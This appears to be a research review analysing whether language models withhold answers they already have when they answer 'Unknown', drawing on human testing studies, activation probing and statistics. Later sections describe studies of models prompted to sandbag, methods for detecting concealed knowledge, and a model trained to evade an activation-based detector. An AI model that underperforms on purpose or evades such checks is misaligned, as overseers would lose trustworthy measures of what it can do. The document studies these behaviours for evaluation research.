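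A penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the radiology residents faced one and still scored at chance on the questions they had declined. Subject matter may account for the rest. The Maastricht tests covered a module that the students had just taken, so they often half-remembered the material when they answered "don't know". The radiology test covers the entire field at every stage of a five-year training programme, and first-year residents answer "don't know" to about 60% of the questions. Many of those questions must be on topics they have never studied, which leaves them with as little to go on as a survey respondent who never learned what office a politician holds.

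The designs also measure accuracy on different sets of answers. Students in Maastricht had to replace every "don't know" on a second look at the questions, while Brown and Pope's respondents replaced only those they were willing to. If people first answer the questions where they have the best hunches, encouraging them to answer will give higher accuracy than forcing them to, but from far fewer answers.

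"Don't know" answers do seem to reflect real uncertainty. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half of the variation in how confident the other respondents were in their answers. The number of people who say "don't know" depends heavily on the question, although temperament may determine which people say it.

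### Which lessons apply to language models

The Mechanical Turk result is the closest human parallel to suppression caused by training. Developers train models to avoid confident falsehoods, and a model could remain cautious on a test that doesn't penalise errors. High accuracy on the rerun isn't enough to show that training was responsible. As with the workers, that would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without the training.

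Students' "don't know" answers are easier to interpret than a model's "Unknown" on a logic puzzle. A student answering a true/false question already knows the statement is one or the other, so removing "don't know" gives no hint about the answer. The human experiments avoid the Bayes' rule problem, which arises when "Unknown" can be the correct label.

More thinking time probably matters less for students as well. Their tests mostly ask for facts, and someone who never learned a drug's side effects can't work them out by trying harder. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a second attempt can find an answer the first one missed. The gap in a model rerun could therefore be larger than the modest one among the Maastricht students.

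Willingness to guess is the hardest idea to transfer from students to models. Researchers who study students treat it as a fairly stable trait that varies between people, and they test hundreds or thousands of people to separate it from knowledge, whereas Ling and colleagues tested three models. A model's willingness to guess can also change greatly with one extra line in the prompt, as it did in Moon's experiment, so a tester who calls a model cautious needs to specify the prompt.

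A student who answers the same question twice remembers the first attempt, so researchers have to either let that memory affect the second answer or compare different people or different questions. A model can answer the same question many times in separate conversations, with and without the abstain option, and no attempt affects the others. Testers can therefore measure its caution and accuracy on each question, which the Dutch researchers could only estimate from averages.

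## Whether the answer was present when the model abstained

A correct answer on the rerun shows only that the answer was *findable*, meaning the model can reach it when it has to commit. It doesn't show that the answer was *withheld*, meaning the model already had it when it chose "Unknown", because the rerun gives the model a second chance to work on the question. Only withholding is suppression, and evidence of it has to come from the moment the model abstained.

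Ling and colleagues believe they have evidence that the correct answer was present when the model abstained. They use the term *Abstention Inflation* for abstentions on answerable questions that they attribute to the extra "Unknown" option. On their account, the model's written reasoning and middle layers still contain the correct answer, but the last layers replace it with "Unknown".

### A proof found in one run and missed in another

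One of their examples comes from FLD, whose sentences are nonsense, so only the stated facts can help. The conclusion is "Kendra is presidential", and the correct label is True. With only "True" and "False" on offer, GPT-5.4-nano proved it:

1. The eccentric waxes animalism and does not still Manzoni.
2. So the eccentric is an adventure.
3. So the eccentric entrenches meningoencephalitis.
4. So the greenbottle is a thirstiness.
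5. So Kendra is presidential.

With "Unknown" available, the model worked backward from the conclusion. It identified that Kendra is presidential if the greenbottle is a thirstiness, then looked for a single fact stating that the greenbottle is a thirstiness. There is none, because deriving this takes the first four steps. The model stopped after one step back and answered "Unknown". In the follow-up rerun, it again found a proof, by a partly different route.

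Ling and colleagues conclude that the model could still prove the conclusion but stopped trying early because "Unknown" was an option. If so, the option did real harm, because a user would get "Unknown" on a question the model can solve. But on this account, the model abandoned its search before finding an answer. The abstaining trace contains no proof, so it gives no sign that the last layers overrode a finished answer.

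The written reasoning may not record everything the model computes, so the model could have found a proof without writing it down. One pair of runs also can't show that the "Unknown" option caused the early stop, since the model may have searched differently the second time. Kendra is also a favourable example, because it comes from the combination of model and dataset where reruns were right only 52.5% of the time.

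### Correct labels in the reasoning

Ling and colleagues examined the traces in bulk with a natural language inference classifier, using each trace as the premise and the puzzle's conclusion as the hypothesis. The classifier's three possible outputs correspond to the labels True, False and Unknown.

By this measure, adding the option barely changed the models' reasoning overall, but made it worse on the questions where they abstained. Overall, the classifier failed to read the correct label from 34.4% of traces without the option and 37.0% with it, while the models' accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On the roughly one third of questions where the models abstained, the failure rate rose from 49.7% to 59.4%, which is enough to account for the whole overall increase.

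The classifier identified 40.6% of the abstaining traces as pointing to the correct label and 37.4% as pointing to the opposite one. Of the traces that pointed to either label, 52.0% pointed to the correct one, compared with 58.2% when the same questions were asked without the "Unknown" option. A split at least as uneven as 52 to 48 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Ling and colleagues concede that this split is indistinguishable from an even one, and that the traces alone don't establish that the answer was still present when the model abstained.

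They still say the 40.6% is of the same order as their 32% known share. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 32% excludes lucky guesses. The equivalent correction for the traces subtracts the 37.4% that point the wrong way, which leaves 3.2%. Given sampling error, the true figure could be as high as about 9%.

The classifier may have missed some correct answers. Without the "Unknown" option, the models answered 79.4% of the questions correctly, but the classifier found the correct label in only 65.6% of the traces. It couldn't process long traces whole, so Ling and colleagues split them into overlapping pieces and used the piece with the strongest evidence for either label. An intermediate step could therefore determine the classifier's result for a trace that reached no conclusion.

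The FOLIO puzzle about Jack suggests that the manual check of 300 samples could be too lenient. Before abstaining, the model had shown only that the conclusion didn't follow from the premises, but the classifier scored this as an answer of "False", and the manual check agreed.

A stricter test would check each abstaining trace for the steps of a valid proof. If a trace contained a complete proof but still ended in "Unknown", the model would clearly have withheld the answer. A trace like Kendra's would count as an unfinished search.

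### "Unknown" in the last layers

A language model computes its next word in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and a final step converts the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next word. The *logit lens* applies that final step to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there.

Ling and colleagues used this method on three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a model with published weights. The model had to answer in one word, either "PROVED" or "DISPROVED" in one prompt, with "UNKNOWN" as a third possibility in the other. At each layer they compared the probability of "UNKNOWN" with the combined probability of the other two words, on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how far adding the option moved this measure at the last layer:

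| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Training | Shift towards "UNKNOWN" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct-SFT | Base model, then examples of instructions and replies | +11.7 |
| Base | Text prediction only | +5.4 |
| RL-Zero-General | Base model, then reinforcement learning without those examples | +0.6 |

If these are natural logarithms, the option multiplied the odds of "UNKNOWN" by about 120,000 in the instruction-tuned version, 220 in the base version and 2 in the third. The sharp rise came only in the last 8 of the 33 layers.

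None of this shows that the model had a "True" or "False" stored. The measure adds the probabilities of "PROVED" and "DISPROVED" together, so it would give the same reading for a model that puts most of that probability on the correct one and a model that splits it evenly. The probability of "UNKNOWN" should also rise in any model that follows instructions, whether or not it has the answer, because one prompt never mentions the word, while the other lists it and explains when to choose it.

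A late turn towards abstaining also seems to be normal. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each part of ten models pushed towards answering or abstaining just before the first word of the reply. When the models rightly abstained on unanswerable questions, the balance still favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, then turned sharply towards abstaining. These questions had no correct answer, so the late turn could not have overridden one.

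Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't read a "True" or "False" from the middle layers. They infer that the answer was there because "UNKNOWN" doesn't rise in those layers and because the models did well in the rerun. But the rerun shows only that the models could find an answer once the "Unknown" option was removed.

As a direct next test, they suggest using a classifier to predict the correct label from the model's middle layers. The tester would need to repeat this with the facts removed to rule out clues in the wording. If a model has published weights and writes out its reasoning, the tester can also run a simpler test by cutting an abstaining trace just before "Unknown" and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" at that point. The model can't reason any further, so a proof it had yet to find can't affect the result. Above-chance accuracy could still come from partial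 knowledge.

### Random words in place of "Unknown"

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with two words unrelated to uncertainty, "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models chose them almost as often. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the abstention rate differed from the rate with "Unknown" by at most 6.2 percentage points, and by 2.5 points on average. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference. The models chose "Cerulean" slightly less often than "Unknown" in three of its six comparisons, and two of those differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

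They conclude that the extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever it is called. But the instruction still mentioned "undetermined" (or "uncertain", on FOLIO), so a model could reasonably infer by elimination that the renamed option had that meaning.

Even if random words worked without that cue, the experiment would test what prompts a model to abstain. An extra option could stop the model before it finds an answer or lead it to discard one it has already found, and the abstention rate would be the same in either case.

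The same limit applies to some of the paper's other tests. Putting "Unknown" first, second or third in the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0 to 2 changed it by at most 7.4 points. The tendency to abstain is evidently robust, but these tests can't distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that stops searching for it, because a model could do either just as reliably.

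### How models explain their abstentions

The models' own explanations for abstaining also can't show whether they had the answer. The models could choose only between calling the question objectively unanswerable, which they nearly always did, and saying that it had been too difficult and they had given up. Neither option covered a model that had the answer and withheld it.

Models also call a question flawed when they actually lack the ability to answer it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions without fixed answer choices. A model could answer, label the question ambiguous or incomplete ("data uncertain"), or label a well-posed question beyond its abilities ("model uncertain"). When asked which joke someone had removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008, models that couldn't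 answer often called the question vague or unverifiable. Another question was how many ways 2,500 chess kings can be placed on a 100 × 100 board under certain conditions. The answer is 2, but a model that couldn't derive it responded that the quantity had no closed form.

The table gives some of the scores for how well models recognise their own limits. Each score combines the share of a model's failures on answerable questions that it labelled "model uncertain" with how reliable that label was. A perfect score is 100.

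| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 53.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 40.5 | 0.0 |

The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, was slightly more accurate on the reasoning questions than the instruct version, yet it scored zero. Ren and colleagues suspect training for strong reasoning leads a model to assume a solution exists and to blame the question when it fails. Confident wrong answers also lower the score, so we can't tell from the zero how often the model blamed the question.

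These models are older, but the range of their scores suggests that the near-unanimous result from Ling and colleagues came from that study's set-up, in which the models had already labelled the conclusion undetermined.

Ren and colleagues also changed the explanations by training Qwen3-4B. They rewarded it for correct answers and correct labels, penalised it for confident errors, and gave it no reward for saying "model uncertain" when it couldn't solve an answerable problem. Its score for recognising its limits on reasoning questions rose from 23.3 to 53.5, while its accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.4%. Training can therefore greatly change the reasons a model gives for abstaining with little change in its ability.

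They also compared prompts that allowed abstention with one that required an answer. On the reasoning questions, accuracy was about the same with both. These were open-ended mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works, so the models seem to have abstained on few problems they could have solved. On the knowledge questions, requiring an answer did raise accuracy.

### Instruction tuning, size and proof length

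Ling and colleagues trace Abstention Inflation to instruction tuning. Their evidence includes the Olmo results and a comparison of four sizes of Gemma 4 before and after tuning. In the two smallest, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest, tuning still raised accuracy, but the difference in abstention mostly disappeared. As model size increased, abstention fell among the tuned models and rose among the untuned ones.

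Their explanation is that training examples mix two kinds of abstention, those where the question has no answer and those where it is too hard for the model. Both produce the same reply and earn the same reward. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the training data. The effect of tuning also fits several accounts of what happens when a model abstains. Training could make the model stop working on a question sooner, require more confidence before it answers, or discard answers it has found.

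The rise in abstention with proof length is more informative, and it appeared in each of the three main models. Abandoned searches would produce this pattern, because a search that stops early misses long proofs more often than short ones. If the models had already found the proofs, it is less clear why length would matter, though longer proofs might lower their confidence. Ling and colleagues recommend extended reasoning, which would make sense if the models were stopping their searches early, but none of their ten experiments tests that remedy.

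Other researchers can download Gemma and Olmo and repeat the work, but the three main models ran on a partner company's own hardware. According to a note in the paper, this made their performance "very different from that of publicly available versions", and the researchers were still looking into it.

### Reading abstention from activations

Several other groups have looked for signs of abstention in models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to showing that models have information they don't use. In each of their ten models, a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, strongly influenced whether the model answered or abstained. The researchers trained a small classifier on these components' output to predict whether a question was answerable. Using the classifier's predictions instead of the models' own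 choices cut abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7% and raised overall accuracy in deciding when to answer by 12.2 percentage points.

So the models' activations contained signs that many of the declined questions were answerable. But a model could detect that a question has an answer without having the answer, just as a student can recognise a well-posed exam question without being able to solve it. The classifier would still be scored as correct in that case. Nguyen and colleagues didn't address whether the models' answers to answerable questions were right.

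Such signals are also of limited use. The evidence in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* came from mathematics problems with flaws such as missing information. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that signals of missing information carry over between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. A detector trained on flawed mathematics problems may therefore be of little use for a logic puzzle that has a proof. Even in mathematics, using the signal doesn't always help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested stopping a model's reasoning once a classifier judged the question unanswerable. Abstention accuracy was 0.792 with the classifier and 0.794 without it.

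Other researchers alter the activations. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differed only in that one gave the model a reason to abstain. For example, one question asked who wrote a real novel and the other asked who wrote an invented one. They averaged the difference in Qwen3-4B's activations over 64 pairs and added this average to the model's middle layers as it read new questions. This *steering* made the model abstain more, even on questions it should have answered, and subtracting the average made it abstain less. They also calculated separate averages for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests. Each one affected the other two kinds of abstention, so the three have something in common inside the model.

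In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions. Results like these show that a change inside the model can suppress an answer it would otherwise give to the same question. But researchers imposed these changes, and ordinary abstentions may have different causes.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, came closer to separating findable answers from absent ones. They gave three models 4,000 short factual questions with "I don't know" allowed, and recorded the most likely answer and five random draws for each. If any of the six was correct, they classed the right answer as reachable, even if the model's most likely reply was to abstain. A classifier reading the activations before the model wrote anything could partly predict which questions had a reachable answer, and did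 better than a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word. Sadeghi and Becker caution that "reachable" doesn't mean the model knows the fact.

They then steered the models towards "unknown" and counted how many more answers turned into abstentions. An uncertain error here is a wrong answer that the model gave in at most two of the five draws, and a confident error is one that it gave in at least four.

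| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 points | +5 points | +7 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 points | +4 points | +3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 points | +2 points | +1 point |

Pushing the models towards abstaining mostly replaced answers they were unsure of and left most correct answers unchanged. This is the expected pattern if models abstain because their evidence is weak, and it counts against a general tendency to override known answers, at least on factual questions in these models.

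When the model's answer was wrong but the right one was reachable, the same push corrected it in 3% to 11% of cases, and a push in a random direction did about as well. Sadeghi and Becker interpret these changes as switches between nearly tied answers, "not as retrieval of the fact". Some successes in a rerun could have the same origin. If "True" and "False" are nearly tied when a model abstains, a small change in the prompt can decide between them, so a correct answer doesn't mean that the model had already settled on it.

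## Why a rerun at chance does not show that the knowledge is absent

GPT-5.4-nano abstained on about 347 of the 500 FLD puzzles and got 52.5% of them right in the rerun. Ling and colleagues report a p-value of 0.39, so guessing would often produce a result at least this far from 50%. This doesn't show that the model couldn't solve any of these puzzles, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 58%. The model may have known anywhere from none to about 15% of the answers, or as many as fifty.

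If the model knew 10% of the answers and guessed the rest, its expected accuracy would be 55%, and a test on 347 questions would miss the difference from chance more than half the time. The table shows how many abstained questions a tester needs for an 80% probability of detecting a given known share on true/false questions, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

| Known share | Expected rerun accuracy | Questions needed |
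|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 3,140 |
| 10% | 55% | 780 |
| 20% | 60% | 190 |
| 32% | 66% | 75 |

The sample size depends on how often the model abstains, so the tester can't freely choose it. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite abstained on only about 77 of the 500 FOLIO puzzles. It got 63.6% of them right in the rerun, which converts to a known share of 27%. Yet the result (p = 0.022) missed the 1% significance level that four of the six combinations of model and dataset reached. At that rate, collecting 780 abstained questions would take about 5,000 puzzles.

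### Right and wrong answers that cancel out

A larger sample doesn't help if confident errors offset the known answers. Suppose a model abstained on 100 true/false questions. It knows 30 of the answers, is confidently wrong about 30, and guesses on the other 40. If half its guesses are right, it gets 30 + 20 = 50 right, and the formula gives a known share of zero. Under the same assumption about guessing, GPT-5.4-nano's 52.5% is compatible with any known share from 5% to 52.5%, even before allowing for sampling error.

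Overall accuracy can also be near chance when the model can solve only some kinds of question. The FLD puzzles need between 1 and 20 steps. Suppose that 60 of the 347 abstained puzzles had short proofs, and that the model got 80% of those right. On the other 287, it sometimes made a mistake partway through and reached the opposite answer, so it got only 47% right. Its overall accuracy would be 52%, and the tester would miss its ability to handle short proofs. Splitting the results by proof length would reveal that ability, but each group would have a smaller sample, and the tester should choose the split before seeing the results.

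Asking each puzzle again with the conclusion negated would also help detect confident errors, because a model that is confidently wrong should switch its answer, just as a model that knows the answer does. A blind guesser switches on about half of the puzzles, while the model with 30 known answers and 30 confident errors would switch on about 80%. Its accuracy would still be 50%, but the tester would know it wasn't guessing on everything.

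### Scores below chance

If a model gets 35 of 100 true/false questions right, luck is a poor explanation, because random guessing would score that low less than twice in 1,000 runs of the test. Reversing every answer would give a score of 65, so the answers contain plenty of information about the questions. Either the model is confidently wrong more often than it is right, or it recognises the correct answers and avoids them.

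Clinical psychologists look for avoidance of correct answers in *symptom validity testing*, which checks whether a patient is exaggerating a problem. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness* that a person who really can't do a forced-choice task should score at chance, so someone who scores significantly lower must be recognising the correct answers.

Suppose a patient who reports severe memory loss looks at 50 pictures, then has to pick out each one when it is paired with a new picture. Someone with no memory of the pictures should get about 25 right, and would get 15 or fewer only about once in 300 tries. Confident error is an unlikely explanation for such a low score, because there is no reason for the new pictures to seem more familiar than the old ones. A logic puzzle offers many ways to reach the wrong answer in good faith, so a score of 30% on abstained FLD puzzles would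 be much weaker evidence of avoidance.

The test also misses most people who fake. Cacioli notes that even they rarely score below chance, and that clinicians rely on several tests together. A patient who answers at random, or deliberately gets some questions right, can hide a good memory without scoring below chance.

### Models told to underperform

Cacioli tried this on language models with 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Every question had ten options, so chance accuracy was 10%. Three small models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, first normally and then after being told to underperform deliberately. Cacioli decided in advance that the idea would pass only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance.

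None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four subjects, including a further condition in which the models had to pick the option least likely to be correct:

| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30–63% | 27–62% | 2–12% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26–63% | 22–60% | 3–8% |
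| Llama 3 8B | 26–58% | 16–42% | 11–34% |

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, but by choosing options E and F more often, and these made up 58% of its answers. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

The last column suggests that Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction explained how. Each of those results comes from only about 167 questions, so just four, at 3% or lower, are clearly below chance after a correction for the number of tests. Even so, models that could avoid the correct answer didn't do so when told to underperform.

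MMLU-Pro's options were always in the same order, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from something about the options that appeared there. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by repeating the experiment with the options rotated by a random number of places. This changed every option's letter but kept its neighbours the same, so it was not a full shuffle. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. With the options rotated, it got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

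That 4.3% is below the 10% chance level, but it mainly reflects Llama's tendency to avoid A, whichever option is correct. The 72.1% suggests that Llama was still using some of its knowledge, because choosing E about half the time regardless of content would have given only about 50% accuracy on the questions where E was correct.

The evidence on individual questions was less clear. Cacioli had planned to call the behaviour position-based only if Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on more than half of the questions. It kept the same letter on 37.3%, followed the content to its new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on the rest. The overall preference for E and F was stable, but it didn't determine each answer.

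A preference for one answer position pushes accuracy on the rerun towards chance. A model that always answered "False" would score 50% on a balanced true/false test no matter how many answers it knew, the same score expected from a model that knew none of them and guessed.

We can't infer from these experiments how often such behaviour occurs, because only one of the three models clearly followed the instruction, all three date from 2024, and the request to underperform was explicit. Cacioli suggests that larger models might avoid correct answers based on their content, in which case scores below chance could become a useful sign of such behaviour.

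### Correct answers that a model never gives

A model can also have information that its answers don't reveal even when nobody asks it to underperform. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They measured knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct one got the higher score.

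One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. Gemma 2 strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The three ways of scoring the answers gave different results:

- Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranked 3 of the 8 pairs correctly.
- Its probability of calling each answer correct, when asked, ranked 5 correctly.
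- A classifier reading its activations ranked all 8 correctly.

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although the classifier ranked it first.

Across the three models, the classifier's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The 40% is a relative difference in ranking scores, not the share of facts that were hidden. On 9% of the questions, the model had never produced the correct answer, but the classifier ranked it above every incorrect one. A stricter count gives 7.2%.

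Asking a model whether an answer is correct is much like asking it a true/false question. This revealed more knowledge than any other output-based measure in every setting, but the classifier revealed even more, so forced choice can also miss knowledge.

It may be wrong to call this hidden knowledge. The classifier needed labelled examples to learn how to read the activations, and the model itself may be unable to use the same information. The classifier's examples of incorrect answers were generated at a very high randomness setting, so it may partly have learned to recognise well-formed answers. A single grading error can also change whether the correct answer ranks first. Another language model graded the answers, and a human check of 1,080 of them put its precision between 91% and 100%, depending on the type of question.

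The practical gain was also small. Choosing the classifier's favourite among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

### One model, two verdicts

Whether a model appears to know anything can depend on the format of the questions. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) studied attempts to make a model lose facts about particular people. They distinguished *unlearning*, which removes the information, from *obfuscation*, which adds false information that competes with it.

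Researchers applied an obfuscation method to Llama 3.1 8B, one pair of people at a time. On open questions, the model often invented answers, such as that the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born in New York. But on five-option questions it got 36.7% right, compared with 74.3% before the training and 20% by chance. The k-option formula converts this to a known share of 21%. Accuracy varied from 18% to 72% between pairs of people, so the average combined near-complete success with complete failure.

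The model answered "yes" to every yes/no question about the same people. It was right on all of the true statements and none of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%. A tester who used only yes/no questions would have found no sign of the knowledge that the five-option questions revealed.

Sun and colleagues also propose a method that trains the model to give every option the same probability. Afterwards the model scored 18.9% on the five-option questions and declined to answer 93% of the open ones. They interpret this as real removal. However, the training aimed directly at chance performance on multiple-choice questions, so reaching it is weak evidence that the facts are gone.

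When the prompt required a yes or no, this model answered "yes" to 78% of the true statements and 58% to 66% of the false ones. Some information may have survived, or the names may have given clues about things like nationality, as Sun and colleagues suggest. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference could also be luck.

### Reading a recognised answer from activations

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to tell a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't have it. The method comes from a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto's version works in three steps:

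1. Record the model's activations at the end of each answer option, using questions that it answers correctly under normal conditions.
2. Average the difference between the correct option and the others. This gives a direction in the activations associated with correct answers.
3. On a new question, find the option that lies furthest along this direction and treat it as the one the model recognises.

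Dingeto tested eight models that were told to answer falsely. The method identified the correct option on 70% to 87% of the questions the models knew and on 28% to 40% of those they didn't, compared with 25% by chance. Because it failed to identify the correct option on 13% to 30% of the known questions, a single reading can't establish whether a model knows a particular answer.

Separating answers a model hid from answers it did not know was harder. The method scored between 0.72 and 0.89 on three models that concealed answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector using only the models' outputs scored between 0.65 and 0.86, and was slightly better on one of the three. On the two models where Dingeto combined the detectors, they did better together than either did alone.

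After one unlearning method, by contrast, the share of correct options identified in Gemma 2 fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers it had never known. Dingeto takes this as evidence that the knowledge was gone, but acknowledges that light further training can sometimes restore unlearned knowledge. A low reading also doesn't show whether training removed the knowledge or the model never had it.

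The activation method fails on models trained to evade it. Dingeto trained one such model, and the method's reading fell to the level for unknown questions. But the model got only 11% of the questions right when it was concealing answers, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Dingeto concludes that it must still have been computing the correct answers somewhere, so accuracy below chance revealed knowledge that the activation method missed.

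The method would be hard to use on abstained logic puzzles because it needs the model to recognise an answer as it reads the options. Dingeto says the method doesn't cover open-ended reasoning. A model that can prove a conclusion only by working through ten steps may not recognise the right option when it first reads it. The detector for hidden answers also needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, which outside testers often don't have.

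### How much a null result can support

A rerun at chance can support an upper limit on the known share if the tester states the assumptions. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the limit is about 15% if the model made no confident errors, guessed at 50%, and tried to answer correctly. Ruling out a known share of 10% would take about 780 abstained questions, the same number needed to detect one. If the model guessed on all of them, the confidence interval would have an 80% probability of staying below 55%, the accuracy expected with a known share of 10%.

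A tester can check some of these assumptions. Reporting accuracy by label would reveal a model that always gives the same answer. Changing the format would help catch a failure like the one Sun and colleagues found. Including puzzles that the model normally solves would test whether it was underperforming in general, although it could still underperform selectively. If accuracy stays at chance through these checks, and when the model has more room to reason, inability becomes the best explanation for most of the abstentions.

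Other results for GPT-5.4-nano also point to inability. Ling and colleagues call it the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on 69.4% of the puzzles but got 61.9% right when it couldn't abstain. However, that 61.9% includes lucky guesses, and by their formula the model knew only 24% of the answers and guessed on the other 76% of the puzzles. A model that abstained on exactly the puzzles it would have guessed on would score 24% with "Unknown" available. GPT-5.4-nano scored 23.2%, so its overall results fit a model that mostly abstained when it would otherwise have guessed.

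Yet the same abstentions include the puzzle about Kendra, for which the model wrote out a proof in the rerun. Chance accuracy over 347 puzzles therefore doesn't mean that the model could solve none of them. If the written reasoning behind twenty correct answers contained valid proofs, that would show that the model can solve at least those twenty puzzles, even if its overall accuracy was exactly 50%.
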